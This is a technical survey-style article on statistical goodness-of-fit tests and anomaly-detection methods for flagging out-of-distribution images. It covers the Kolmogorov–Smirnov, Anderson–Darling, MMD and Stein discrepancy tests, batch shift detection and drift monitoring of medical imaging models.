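# Goodness-of-fit tests and anomaly detection methods for flagging out-of-distribution inputs

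## Outliers, statistical tests and the geometry of image data

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different distribution than a model's training data. The usual test case is an image classifier, which outputs a probability for each class it covers. These probabilities always add up to one, so a network trained on cats and dogs divides its whole probability between "cat" and "dog" even when the image shows an airplane. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that such a classifier can mislabel the airplane with high confidence if the image contains features that separate cats from dogs. Flagging inputs that fit none of the classes therefore requires further computation.

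Most methods build a description of the in-distribution data (data from the distribution that produced the training set) and measure how far a new input departs from it. Another approach is to collect OOD images and train on them too. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, object that there are endless possible OOD images, and that a network able to both classify in-distribution images and reject OOD ones might have to be extremely large.

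Some departures matter more than others. Li and colleagues call the appearance of a new class, such as the airplane above, a semantic shift, and it leaves the classifier with no correct label to give. In a covariate shift, the labels still apply but the pictures look different, as when cartoons of cats replace photographs of cats. A good classifier might still label the cartoons correctly, so flagging them could be a nuisance.

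### Batches, pairs of batches and single inputs

Statisticians have studied unusual observations since the 19th century, and their tools answer several different questions that are easy to run together.

A goodness-of-fit test checks whether a batch of data could have come from one fully specified distribution, for example whether 600 rolls of a die fit the probabilities of a fair die. With images, the specified distribution is usually a generative model, a network that can produce new images. The models relevant here can also assign a probability density to any given image. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) framed out-of-distribution detection as a goodness-of-fit test in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, and assumed nothing about where the batch came from if not from the model.

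A two-sample test compares two batches, such as last year's hospital scans and this week's, to test whether they come from the same distribution, without requiring that distribution to be specified. In single-input detection, the system must instead accept or flag each image individually.

OOD images are much easier to detect as a batch than individually because weak evidence from each image adds up. Suppose OOD images score, on average, a third of a standard deviation higher than in-distribution ones. That difference is nearly useless for judging one image, but the average of 100 independent scores has a standard error of only a tenth of a standard deviation, so the same shift amounts to 3.3 standard errors. However, an alarm on a batch does not identify which images are OOD, and one strange image among 99 ordinary ones will barely move the average.

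A batch can also be strange when none of its images is, as with one hundred copies of the same ordinary cat photograph. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, use the term group anomaly for a set of related points that are anomalous together. Detectors that score images one at a time cannot find group anomalies.

### Outlier detection and novelty detection

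Methods for single inputs differ in what they assume about the training data. *Novelty and Outlier Detection*, a page in the documentation of the Python machine learning library scikit-learn, distinguishes two cases. In outlier detection, the training data already contain unusual points, and the method has to fit the dense regions and ignore the outliers. In novelty detection, the training data are clean, and the method compares new observations with them.

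This has a practical consequence. An outlier detector has to assume that outliers are scattered, since a tight cluster of them would look like one more crowded region. A novelty detector can cope with a tight cluster of new points as long as it lies where the training data are sparse. Flagging OOD inputs to a trained classifier is mostly novelty detection, because the developer has a training set and treats it as clean. (Large image collections scraped from the web may not deserve that treatment.)

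Researchers do not use the terms "anomaly", "outlier" and "novelty" consistently. Ruff and colleagues describe a usage in which, for a distribution of cats, a dog is an anomaly, a cat of a rare breed such as the LaPerm is an outlier, and a cat of a newly created breed is a novelty. They then drop the distinction because the detection methods are usually the same. However, the LaPerm is a legitimate cat from the training distribution, and any method that treats rare inputs as OOD will tend to flag it.

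### Errors, p-values and AUROC

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, here that the input or batch is in-distribution, and rejects it only if the evidence against it is strong. The detector computes a score that is higher for more unusual inputs. The p-value is the probability of a score at least as high as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. A p-value of 0.01 does not mean that the input has a 1% chance of being in-distribution, because that chance also depends on how common OOD inputs are.

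The user then picks a threshold, and the detector flags every input that scores above it. The false-alarm rate, or type I error rate, is the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector flags. Power is the share of OOD inputs that it flags at a fixed false-alarm rate. The OOD inputs it doesn't flag are misses, or type II errors.

In a simple example, ten in-distribution images held out of training have scores of 1 through 10, and five OOD images have scores of 4.5, 8.5, 9.5, 11 and 12. Only one of the ten in-distribution scores is at least 9.5, so a crude estimate of the p-value for the OOD image at 9.5 is 0.1. A detector that flags scores above 9 flags one of the ten in-distribution images and three of the five OOD images, so its false-alarm rate is 10% and its power is 60%.

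AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution input. In the example, the OOD image has the higher score in 4 + 8 + 9 + 10 + 10 = 41 of the 50 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.82. Random guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that OOD inputs tend to score as more normal than the training data, which happens with some image models.

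The detectors in the later sections differ mainly in how they compute the score. Statistical tests compare whole distributions. Distance methods measure how far an input lies from the training data or from their centre, and one-class methods draw a boundary around those data. Isolation methods score a point by how few random cuts of the space it takes to separate it from the rest. Reconstruction methods use a model to compress and rebuild the input, and take the error as the score. Density methods fit a probability distribution and evaluate it at the input.

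### The image sets and the usual experiment

Papers in this field repeatedly use the same few public image datasets. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. FashionMNIST has the same format but shows items of clothing, and NotMNIST shows the letters A to J in various typefaces. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all small colour photographs, in ten classes including frogs, horses, ships and trucks. CIFAR-100 is the same size but has 100 classes. SVHN contains house numbers cropped from street photographs. CelebA contains celebrity faces, which researchers often shrink to 32 by 32 pixels to match CIFAR and SVHN.

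In the standard experiment, researchers train a model on one image dataset, treat the test images of another as OOD, and measure how well a score separates the two. CIFAR-10 and SVHN are a far-OOD pair, since CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles are easy to tell from SVHN's house numbers. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are a near-OOD pair because their photographs are similar but show different classes of objects.

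Liang and colleagues compared their method, ODIN, with an earlier baseline by Hendrycks and Gimpel on a series of such pairs. The baseline treats a low top probability from the classifier as a sign of an OOD input. ODIN flattens the probabilities and changes the pixels slightly to raise the top one, which widens the gap between in-distribution and OOD images. They set the threshold to accept 95% of in-distribution images. With a network trained on CIFAR-10, and crops from a collection of everyday photographs called TinyImageNet as the OOD images, the baseline missed 34.7% of the OOD images and ODIN missed 4.3%. In the terms used above, the power rose from 65.3% to 95.7% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. (Their paper counts in-distribution images as the positives, so its "false positive rate" is the share of OOD images that a method misses.) These results are from 2017, but Li and colleagues wrote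 in 2025 that simple scores like the baseline's still tend to match the state of the art on newer benchmarks.

The baseline had a high AUROC in that experiment, 0.953, but still missed about a third of the OOD images. When OOD images are rare, false alarms can also far outnumber correct detections. If 100 images in a stream of 100,000 were OOD, a detector with the baseline's error rates would catch about 65 of them and raise about 5,000 false alarms.

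These experiments may also measure more than they appear to. Liang and colleagues prepared TinyImageNet in two ways, by cutting out a 32 by 32 patch and by shrinking the whole picture. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, the baseline missed 67.8% of the patches and 82.2% of the shrunken pictures. Both versions come from the same collection with the same classes, so a good part of the difficulty lies in the preparation. They attribute the difference to patches holding only local detail, while shrunken pictures keep the overall layout and so look more like CIFAR. They also tuned ODIN on 1,000 images from each OOD set, which a deployed system would not have, although they report that the choice of tuning set appears to matter little.

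### What 3,072 dimensions do to density

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, or one point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The discussion below relies on two facts about such spaces.

The simplest way to estimate a density is with a histogram, which divides each axis into bins and counts the training points in each cell. A new point counts as unusual if its cell is empty or nearly so. With m bins on each of d axes there are m^d cells, which is why the University of Basel's *Density Estimation* lecture slides restrict the method to low dimensions. At ten bins per axis, even five axes give 100,000 cells, twice the number of training images in CIFAR-10, and a small colour image gives 10^3072. Practically every new image would fall in an empty cell, whether it was OOD or not. Many classical goodness-of-fit tests also work poorly in high dimensions. They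 rely on the empirical distribution function, which records the share of the data lying below each value, and Nalisnick and colleagues note that these functions lose statistical strength exponentially as dimension grows.

The other fact, which is much less intuitive, is that samples from a high-dimensional distribution can lie far from where its density is highest. A standard Gaussian in d dimensions, in which every coordinate is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, is densest at the centre. But each squared coordinate averages 1, so the squared distance from the centre averages d, and the distance itself is close to √d. Wegner (2021), in *Lecture Notes on High-Dimensional Data*, proves that the average distance differs from √d by at most 1/√d, and that the variance of the distance never exceeds 2, however large d is. In his simulations, 100 random points in 10,000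 dimensions had an average distance of 100.03 with a variance of 0.52. In a million dimensions the figures were 1,000.03 and 0.44.

Almost all samples from a standard Gaussian in d = 3,072 dimensions lie about 55.4 from the origin, in a thin shell called the Gaussian annulus. Substituting this d into a bound from *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (2024) shows that fewer than one sample in two million can lie outside the range from 49.6 to 60.7. Distances between pairs of samples are concentrated in a similar way, which causes trouble for nearest-neighbour methods.

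Now compare the densities. The log-density of the standard Gaussian at a point x is

log p(x) = −(d/2) log(2π) − ‖x‖²/2,

where ‖x‖ is the distance from the centre. The first term is the same everywhere. The second is 0 at the centre and −d/2 at distance √d, so the centre is ahead by d/2 = 1,536 nats (units of natural logarithm), a factor of roughly 10^667 in density. And yet no sample ever turns up there. The reason is volume. The probability of landing at a distance of about r is proportional to r^(d−1) · exp(−r²/2), the amount of room at that distance times the density there. The room grows so fast with r that it overwhelms the falling density until r is about 55.

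Nalisnick and colleagues illustrate this with a Gaussian centred on a uniformly grey image. The grey image has the highest density, but the samples never resemble it. *Typical Yet Unlikely and Normally Abnormal* (2022) applies the same reasoning to people, arguing that someone close to the average on many characteristics at once would be rare and could reasonably count as an outlier.

This is a problem for the textbook definition of an anomaly, which Ruff and colleagues give as a point where the density of normal data falls below some threshold. By that definition, the grey image is the most normal image possible. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) describes the result as a discrepancy between high-density regions and the points one would expect to be inliers. One response is to look for inputs whose log-density is close to the average, a region called the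 typical set, rather than high.

Real images are not Gaussian and their neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so the figures of 55 and 1,536 apply only to the toy case. But trained models show something similar. Nalisnick and colleagues recall a generative model of FashionMNIST that assigned an all-black image the highest density of any input tested, although nobody had ever observed the model generating one.

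### From pixels to network features

Closeness in pixel values is also a poor guide to closeness in content. Ruff and colleagues give the example of a dog whose fur matches the colour and texture of some cats. Pixel by pixel, the dog can be closer to those cats than various breeds of cat are to one another. Similar backgrounds can make two pictures close in pixel values even when the objects in front are entirely different.

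Researchers therefore usually replace the pixels with network features, the activations that a trained network computes for the image, most often in the layer just before its output. These features typically number in the hundreds or low thousands, fewer than the pixel values, and training has already grouped images by class and separated the classes. The distance between two feature vectors may then reflect what the images show. The review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) describes the approach as effective but adds that the best results often require special training of the network.

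The substitution assumes that features which separate the known classes will also separate unknown classes from them, but training gives no reason for that to hold. Li and colleagues trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, and tested it on dogs. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, and their features overlapped heavily. The Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure of how far a feature vector lies from the training classes, gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

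Li and colleagues then tried to find the best performance any feature-based detector could achieve. Using features from networks trained on ImageNet, a large image collection with 1,000 classes, they fitted an "oracle", a linear classifier trained on images labelled as in-distribution or OOD. Real detectors don't have these labels. The oracle could not cleanly separate the two groups on the harder OOD sets, and Li and colleagues treat the remaining error as irreducible for every method that uses those features. This slightly overstates the result, because a nonlinear classifier might separate the groups better.

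## The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on batches of images

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which Andrey Kolmogorov proposed in 1933, is one of the most widely used goodness-of-fit tests. It works on batches of single numbers, and its guarantees do not hold for lists of numbers such as the 3,072 pixel values in a 32×32 color image. Researchers who apply it to images therefore reduce each image to a few numbers and test those.

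### The statistic in one dimension

The empirical distribution function F_n(x) of a batch of n numbers is the share of them that are at most x. Its graph is a staircase that starts at 0, rises by 1/n at each number in the batch and ends at 1. The KS statistic is the largest gap between this staircase and F(x), the distribution function under the null hypothesis:

D = max over x of |F_n(x) − F(x)|.

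Suppose the null hypothesis is that the numbers are uniform between 0 and 1, so that F(x) = x, and the batch in sorted order is 0.05, 0.12, 0.21, 0.25, 0.33, 0.38, 0.46, 0.58, 0.71 and 0.90. Seven of the ten numbers are at most 0.46, so the staircase is at 0.70 when F(x) is 0.46. This gap of 0.24 is the largest, so D = 0.24. Checking both sides of each of the ten steps is enough to find the largest gap, because the staircase is flat between steps.

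Whether 0.24 is a large gap depends on n. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability that D reaches ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²n), a bound from the 1950s that Jacobs and Phillips (2025) recall in *Efficient and Stable Multi-Dimensional Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance*. For the ten numbers above, the bound is 0.63, so the gap is no evidence against uniformity. For the same gap in a batch of 100, the bound is 0.00002.

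The two-sample version replaces F with the empirical distribution function of a reference batch. For a deployed image model, this batch usually comes from held-out in-distribution images.

The KS test is weak in the tails. If 1% of the distribution should lie below some x and 3% of the batch does, the batch has three times too many extreme values, but the gap is only 0.02. The Anderson–Darling statistic corrects for this:

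A² = n ∫ (F_n(x) − F(x))² / [F(x)(1 − F(x))] dF(x).

The denominator, divided by n, is the variance of F_n(x) under the null hypothesis, so each squared gap is scaled by the size expected from chance at that point. F(1 − F) is 0.25 at the median and 0.0099 where F = 0.01, so a squared gap at F = 0.01 counts about 25 times as much as one at the median. In the example, A² is 0.74. Moving the smallest number from 0.05 to 0.0001 leaves D at 0.24 but raises A² to 1.26, still well short of the 2.49 needed for significance at the 5% level. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends Anderson–Darling where shifts in rare events are critical.

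The KS test can also overlook clusters. *Estimation of Goodness-of-Fit in Multidimensional Analysis Using Distance to Nearest Neighbor* compares four evenly spaced points at 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1 with four points stacked in pairs at 1/4 and 3/4. Both sets have D = 1/4 when tested against a uniform distribution.

### Why one table of critical values is enough

Both statistics are distribution-free in one dimension, meaning that their behaviour under the null hypothesis is the same for every continuous F. If the null hypothesis is true, replacing each number x with F(x) gives numbers that are uniform between 0 and 1. The replacement preserves their order, so every step of the staircase keeps its height and every gap keeps its size. D and A² therefore behave as they would for uniform data, and one table of critical values works for heights, incomes or pixel brightness.

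The two-sample KS statistic depends only on how the two batches interleave when sorted together. If both come from the same continuous distribution, every interleaving is equally likely. This makes the test convenient for monitoring because it doesn't require knowing the distribution.

The one-sample tables assume that F was fixed in advance. If the user estimates F's mean or variance from the same batch, F fits the batch too well and the tables no longer apply.

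### Why it fails in many dimensions

Points in several dimensions have no natural order. The usual extension of the cumulative distribution function defines F(z) as the probability that a point is at most z in every coordinate, but the choice of "at most" over "at least" in each coordinate is arbitrary. In one dimension this choice doesn't matter, because the share of points above x follows from the share below it. In d dimensions there are 2^d ways to make the choice, each giving its own share of points, and *Validation of Bayesian posterior distributions using a multidimensional Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* (2014) notes that 2^d − 1 of these shares are independent.

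Even with one corner fixed, the largest gap no longer has to occur at a data point. Rolke (2026), in *Power Studies For Two-Sample and Goodness-of-Fit Methods For Multivariate Data*, explains that it can occur at any combination of the data points' coordinates, which gives n^d places to check. For 64 small colour images, that is 64^3072, a number with more than 5,500 digits. Checking only the data points is feasible, and Rolke found that it can work well, though it probably loses some power.

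The test also stops being distribution-free. Replacing each coordinate with its own F(x) makes every coordinate uniform but preserves the dependence between coordinates, which affects the null distribution. If the two coordinates of every point are equal, all the points lie on a line and D behaves as it does in one dimension. If they are independent, the maximum is taken over corners throughout the plane and D tends to be larger. No single table of critical values covers both cases, so Rolke gets p-values by simulating data from the null distribution or, with two samples, by repeatedly shuffling the points between them.

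The most serious problem for images is that the test loses power in high dimensions. With independent coordinates, the share of the distribution below the median in all of them is 2^−d, or about one in a million for d = 20, so F_n is zero over most of the space. In 3,072 independent dimensions, F(z) reaches one half only when z exceeds 99.98% of the values in every coordinate, so the test mostly compares the distributions in a remote corner of the space. Pixels are correlated, so the effect is less extreme for real images. In *Accelerated Computation of a High Dimensional Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance* (2021), a multi-dimensional KS test appeared to need more samples on two datasets as the dimension rose from 2 to 7.

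Jacobs and Phillips prove that the number of samples needed to estimate the multi-dimensional KS distance to a given accuracy grows only linearly with the dimension d, not exponentially as an earlier survey claimed. However, two very different image distributions can have a tiny KS distance for the reason above, and an accurate estimate doesn't help much then. Their fast algorithms also handle at most four dimensions, and they think it unlikely that equally fast ones exist beyond that.

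### Many small tests: "Failing Loudly"

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) studies the usual way around these problems, which is to reduce each image to K numbers, run a two-sample KS test on each of the K coordinates, and combine the results.

With 32 independent tests at a false-alarm rate of 5% each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^32, or 81%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted rate by the number of tests, so the detector raises an alarm only if the smallest of the 32 p-values is below 0.05/32 ≈ 0.0016. This keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5% however the coordinates depend on one another, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. The correction lowers the test's power, especially when the coordinates are highly correlated and the tests largely repeat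 each other.

Rabanser and colleagues compared several reductions. They used principal component analysis to keep the 32 directions in which the training images vary most. They also tried 32 random projections and the 32-number codes of two autoencoders (networks with a narrow middle layer), one trained to rebuild images and one untrained. Black-box shift detection used the ten class probabilities from an ordinary classifier. They also tested the classifier's predicted labels with a chi-squared test, which compares class counts. They trained a "domain classifier" to distinguish the new batch from the reference batch, and checked whether it did better than chance on images not used to train it.

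They applied these detectors to MNIST and CIFAR-10 with the following shifts:

- Gaussian noise at three strengths
- rotation, translation and zoom, also at three strengths
- adversarial changes, which are small pixel changes chosen to fool a classifier
- removal of some or all images of one class
- combinations, such as a batch containing only class 0 with some of its images rotated and zoomed

Most shifts affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images. The table gives the share of shifted batches that each method detected, averaged over all the simulated shifts.

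| Numbers tested | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Principal components | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Random projections | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Untrained autoencoder | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Trained autoencoder | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Classifier's probabilities | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
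| Classifier's predicted labels | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Domain classifier | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test worked best on the classifier's probabilities at every batch size, which is useful because anyone who runs a classifier already has them. With 100 and 1,000 images, this approach also outperformed the best version of maximum mean discrepancy, a test that compares whole vectors at once. Maximum mean discrepancy did slightly better with only ten images.

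In theory, the classifier should detect a shift in which only the class proportions change, because the distribution of its predictions must then change too, provided its confusion matrix is invertible. It also did surprisingly well on noise and rotation, where this argument doesn't apply. Part of its advantage may come from correcting for only ten tests, which gives a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of 0.0016.

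The averages combine shifts with very different detection rates. Using the classifier's probabilities, Rabanser and colleagues always detected batches of 20 images that contained only class 0. They detected the strongest noise in 63% of cases with 100 images and in all cases with 10,000, but the weakest noise in only 10% of cases with 10,000. They detected the removal of images of one class in 7% of cases with 100 images and 40% with 1,000.

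### How a shift can escape

This kind of test cannot detect a shift that leaves the distribution of each of the K numbers unchanged. This can happen when the shift affects only information that the reduction discards. For example, many different images share the same ten class probabilities, so the images can change while the probabilities stay the same. Rabanser and colleagues thought such shifts very unlikely to arise by accident, but did not offer their method as a defence against an attacker who creates them on purpose.

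A shift can also change how the K numbers vary together without changing the distribution of any one of them. *A Test for Equality of Distributions in High Dimensions* (2010) gives an example of two nine-dimensional normal distributions. Every coordinate has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in both, but neighbouring coordinates are independent in one distribution and correlated in the other. Nine separate KS tests, one per coordinate, would have no power to detect the difference, whatever the batch size.

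Finally, a shift can be hard to detect because it affects few images. If a share δ of the batch is OOD, the gap between the underlying distribution functions cannot exceed δ, even if the OOD images look nothing like the rest. Substituting ε = 0.1 and a threshold of 0.005 into the bound of Jacobs and Phillips gives n ≈ 300. With 10% OOD images and an unlimited reference batch, a batch therefore needs roughly 300 images before even the largest possible gap becomes significant. In the experiments, shifts affecting 10% of images were detected 28% of the time with 200 images and 44% with 500. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that detectors for single inputs may suit this case better.

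### Benford's law as a test on one image

A single image contains enough numbers to form a batch of its own. O'Mahony, O'Sullivan and Nikolov (2024), in *On the detection of anomalous or out-of-distribution data in vision models*, used this to compare images with Benford's law, which gives the frequency of first digits in many natural quantities as

p(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d).

Under Benford's law, 30.1% of numbers should start with 1 and 4.6% with 9. In natural photographs, the coefficients of a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a patch of pixels as a sum of waves, roughly follow this law, though the pixel values do not. O'Mahony and colleagues converted each image to greyscale, cut it into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, transformed each block and counted the first digits of the coefficients. Their score was the difference between the distribution of these digits and Benford's law, measured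 by the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

O'Mahony and colleagues applied the method to 50,000 ImageNet photographs and to versions of them corrupted with glass blur, reduced contrast, fog or Gaussian noise. Blur, reduced contrast and fog raised the median score, and for blur and contrast it rose further as the corruption became more severe. Gaussian noise at the low and middle severities did not raise the median, even though it lowered the accuracy of AlexNet, an early image classifier. They suggest that noise may disturb the distribution of the coefficients on which the method relies.

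They also acknowledge that the method may not detect new classes, which makes sense because a sharp photograph of an unfamiliar animal is still a natural photograph. They compared medians and did not report detection rates, so it is unclear how many corrupted images the score would flag at a tolerable false-alarm rate. Later work similarly applies the Anderson–Darling test to the latent vector that a generative model computes for a single image.

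### Do alarms on deployed models mean lower accuracy?

*AEGIS*, a framework for overseeing medical AI after release, runs a KS test on each monitored feature with a Bonferroni correction. It reports minor drift when 30% to 70% of the features have shifted and major drift when more than 90% have. A harmful shift confined to a few features would not reach the 30% threshold.

In some cases the alarms do coincide with lower accuracy. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support*, a 2023 study of a chest X-ray model, combined a KS test with a random forest (a classifier that averages many decision trees). The test flagged sudden changes in the manufacturer of the X-ray machine, patient age and hospital department, and the model performed worse after each change. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour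 and Tonguz (2026) trained classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and ran them on another with matching classes. The accuracy of their smallest network fell from 98.2% to 84.4%. KS and several other tests on its features generally detected the change more often as the batch grew from 16 to 64 images. The scores for single images reached AUROCs of only 0.71 to 0.77. But they did not test any shifts that left accuracy unchanged, so their results cannot show whether an alarm indicates a drop in accuracy.

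These tests can easily detect harmless shifts. Rabanser and colleagues tested MNIST's official split into training and test images, which is supposed to be random, and detected a shift. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right, and a KS test on the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The researchers judged this shift harmless. In another experiment, they split photographs of 100 objects by camera angle. The tests detected the difference between the halves, but the classifier was just as accurate on both.

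Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, examined 239,235 chest X-rays taken before and after COVID-19 reached a Canadian hospital group. They applied maximum mean discrepancy, rather than KS, to an autoencoder's codes together with the classifier's outputs. The test detected the arrival of COVID-19, with some delay, while the classifier's average AUROC across 14 findings barely changed. The shift is still hard to call harmless, because a classifier with no label for a new disease cannot report it. Detection also depended on batch size. When they artificially increased the proportion of male patients, 500 images were never enough for a p-value below 0.1, and 4,000 images gave one below 0.05 only once the increase reached 40%.

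*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) also used maximum mean discrepancy on chest X-ray models. The researchers altered the network features only in directions that have no effect on the last layer's 18 outputs, which stayed the same to within rounding error. A test on the features, reduced to 64 principal components, raised an alarm in all six cases, while a test on the outputs raised none. A further change, made only in directions outside those 64 components, also raised none, which confirms that testing reduced features can miss a shift in the directions that the reduction discards.

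Badea and colleagues then applied 30 artificial changes, such as blur, rotation and altered brightness, to batches of 200 X-rays. The feature test raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output test in 52%. However, using the feature test to predict how much the model's probabilities had worsened worked no better than assuming the average worsening every time. The shift in the average output probability was a much better predictor. For two other measures of performance, including the model's ability to rank sick patients above healthy ones, the feature test was the better predictor. The shifts were synthetic and the two main models were weak, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71 for recognising disease, but the contrast between features and outputs also appeared in two somewhat better models.

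These results make it hard to use an alarm as a measure of harm. They also complicate the advice in "Failing Loudly" to test the classifier's outputs, because in Badea and colleagues' experiments, tests on outputs missed many changes that tests on features detected. A hospital should probably monitor features if it wants to detect the use of a new scanner, and outputs if it mainly cares about the quality of its predicted probabilities.

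*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) introduces D3M, a method intended to raise an alarm only when a shift degrades the model. The more direct solution is to get labels. Kore and colleagues propose using an alarm to decide when to re-evaluate the model on labelled data. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the images that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to the new batch, then checking the model's accuracy on those. In their experiments, this required one label for every 100 to 1,000 images.

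## The kernel two-sample test and its power in high dimensions

Testing one feature at a time cannot reveal a change in how features vary together. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) presents a test that compares whole points, using a quantity called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The test needs only a way to measure how similar two points are, so the points can be pixel vectors, network features or graphs.

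### From similarities to a distance between distributions

A kernel k(x, y) measures the similarity of two points. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2γ²),

which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as their distance grows. The bandwidth γ sets how quickly it falls.

Each point x has a similarity to every possible point t, and together these similarities form a function of t. Averaging these functions over a distribution P gives the mean embedding of P, whose value at t is the average similarity between t and a random draw from P. MMD is the distance between the mean embeddings of two distributions P and Q. Its square simplifies to

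MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y),

where x and x′ are independent draws from P, and y and y′ are independent draws from Q. In words, it is the average similarity within P, plus the average within Q, minus twice the average between them.

MMD is also the largest gap between the average of f under P and its average under Q, over all f in a certain class of smooth functions. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance has the same form but uses step functions.

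To estimate MMD² from two batches, the test replaces each expectation with an average over pairs of points. It doesn't pair any point with itself, because including those pairs would bias the estimate upwards. Suppose one batch is 0, 1, 2 and the other is 3, 4, 5, and the kernel is 2^(−|x − y|), so that similarity halves with each unit of distance. The three pairs within each batch have similarities 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, which average 0.4167. The nine pairs across the batches average 0.1701. The estimate is therefore 0.4167 + 0.4167 − 2 × 0.1701 = 0.493.

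A permutation test shows whether 0.493 is large. If both batches come from the same distribution, the labels are arbitrary, so the test shuffles them and recomputes the estimate. Six numbers can be split into two labelled batches of three in 20 ways. Only the observed split and its mirror image reach 0.493, so the p-value is 2/20 = 0.1. The split into 0, 2, 4 and 1, 3, 5 gives −0.27, because the estimate can be negative although MMD² itself cannot. Two batches of three can never give a smaller p-value in this test, however far apart they are. With four in each batch there are 70 splits, and the minimum is 2/70 = 0.029. For larger batches, a few hundred random shuffles are enough to estimate the p-value.

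The permutation test keeps the false-alarm rate at the chosen level in any dimension, so a high dimension can hurt only its power. Gretton and colleagues also derived thresholds that hold for every distribution without shuffling the data, but these are very conservative. In one experiment comparing gene activity in normal and tumour tissue, with 25 samples of each, the tests with these thresholds never detected the difference, while a test that set its threshold by resampling the pooled data detected it 99% of the time.

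### What the choice of kernel determines

A characteristic kernel gives different distributions different mean embeddings, so MMD is zero only if P = Q. Gaussian and Laplace kernels are characteristic, but the kernel (1 + xy)² is not. Its mean embedding depends only on the mean and variance of P, so MMD is zero for any two distributions that share both, even if one has much heavier tails.

With a characteristic kernel, the power of the test against any fixed difference approaches 1 as the batches grow. How large they must be depends on the difference, and Gretton and colleagues show how to construct, for any given batch size, a difference that every two-sample test fails to detect reliably. For example, a faulty camera system might replay random pictures from a store of 10,000, all randomly sampled from the training distribution. A batch of 100 has about a 61% chance of containing no repeats,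 in which case a test without access to the store can't distinguish it from a fresh batch.

The bandwidth also matters. If γ is close to zero, every point resembles only itself, and if γ is huge, all points look alike. The estimated MMD² approaches zero in both cases. Gretton and colleagues compromised by setting γ to the median distance between points in the pooled sample, which is 2 in the example above. They had no theory to justify this "median heuristic", but it is still common.

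The standard test was extremely sensitive to the choice of kernel in the simulations of *Kernel Two-Sample Testing via Directional Components Analysis* (2025). The paper also shows that a very wide Gaussian kernel reduces the test to a comparison of squared Euclidean distances. This comparison can detect only a difference in means, because all other terms cancel in the formula for MMD².

### Testing a batch against a model

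Sometimes the user has a model of the in-distribution data and wants to test a batch against it. Many models specify a density only up to a constant, q(x) = f(x)/Z, where Z is an integral over the whole space that is usually infeasible to compute for images. Liu, Lee and Jordan (2016), in *A Kernelized Stein Discrepancy for Goodness-of-fit Tests*, avoid computing Z by using only the gradient of the log-density, s(x) = ∇ log q(x). Since log q(x) = log f(x) − log Z and Z doesn't depend on x, the gradient of log Z is zero.

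Their test relies on Stein's identity. In one dimension, if x comes from q, then

E[s(x) g(x) + g′(x)] = 0

for every smooth function g that meets a mild condition at the boundaries. For a standard Gaussian, s(x) = −x. Choosing g(x) = 1 gives E[x] = 0, and choosing g(x) = x gives E[x²] = 1. Each g is therefore a check on some aspect of the batch, here its mean and its variance. The kernelized Stein discrepancy is the largest violation over a class of smooth functions like the one that defines MMD. It can be estimated by averaging the following quantity over all pairs of different points in the batch:

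u(x, x′) = s(x)ᵀs(x′) k(x, x′) + s(x)ᵀ∇ₓ′k(x, x′) + s(x′)ᵀ∇ₓk(x, x′) + trace(∇ₓ∇ₓ′k(x, x′)).

A bootstrap sets the threshold by giving the points random weights and recomputing the average many times. The number of pairs grows with the square of the batch size, and *Computationally efficient goodness-of-fit tests through kernelized Stein discrepancy* (2025) is one attempt to reduce the computation.

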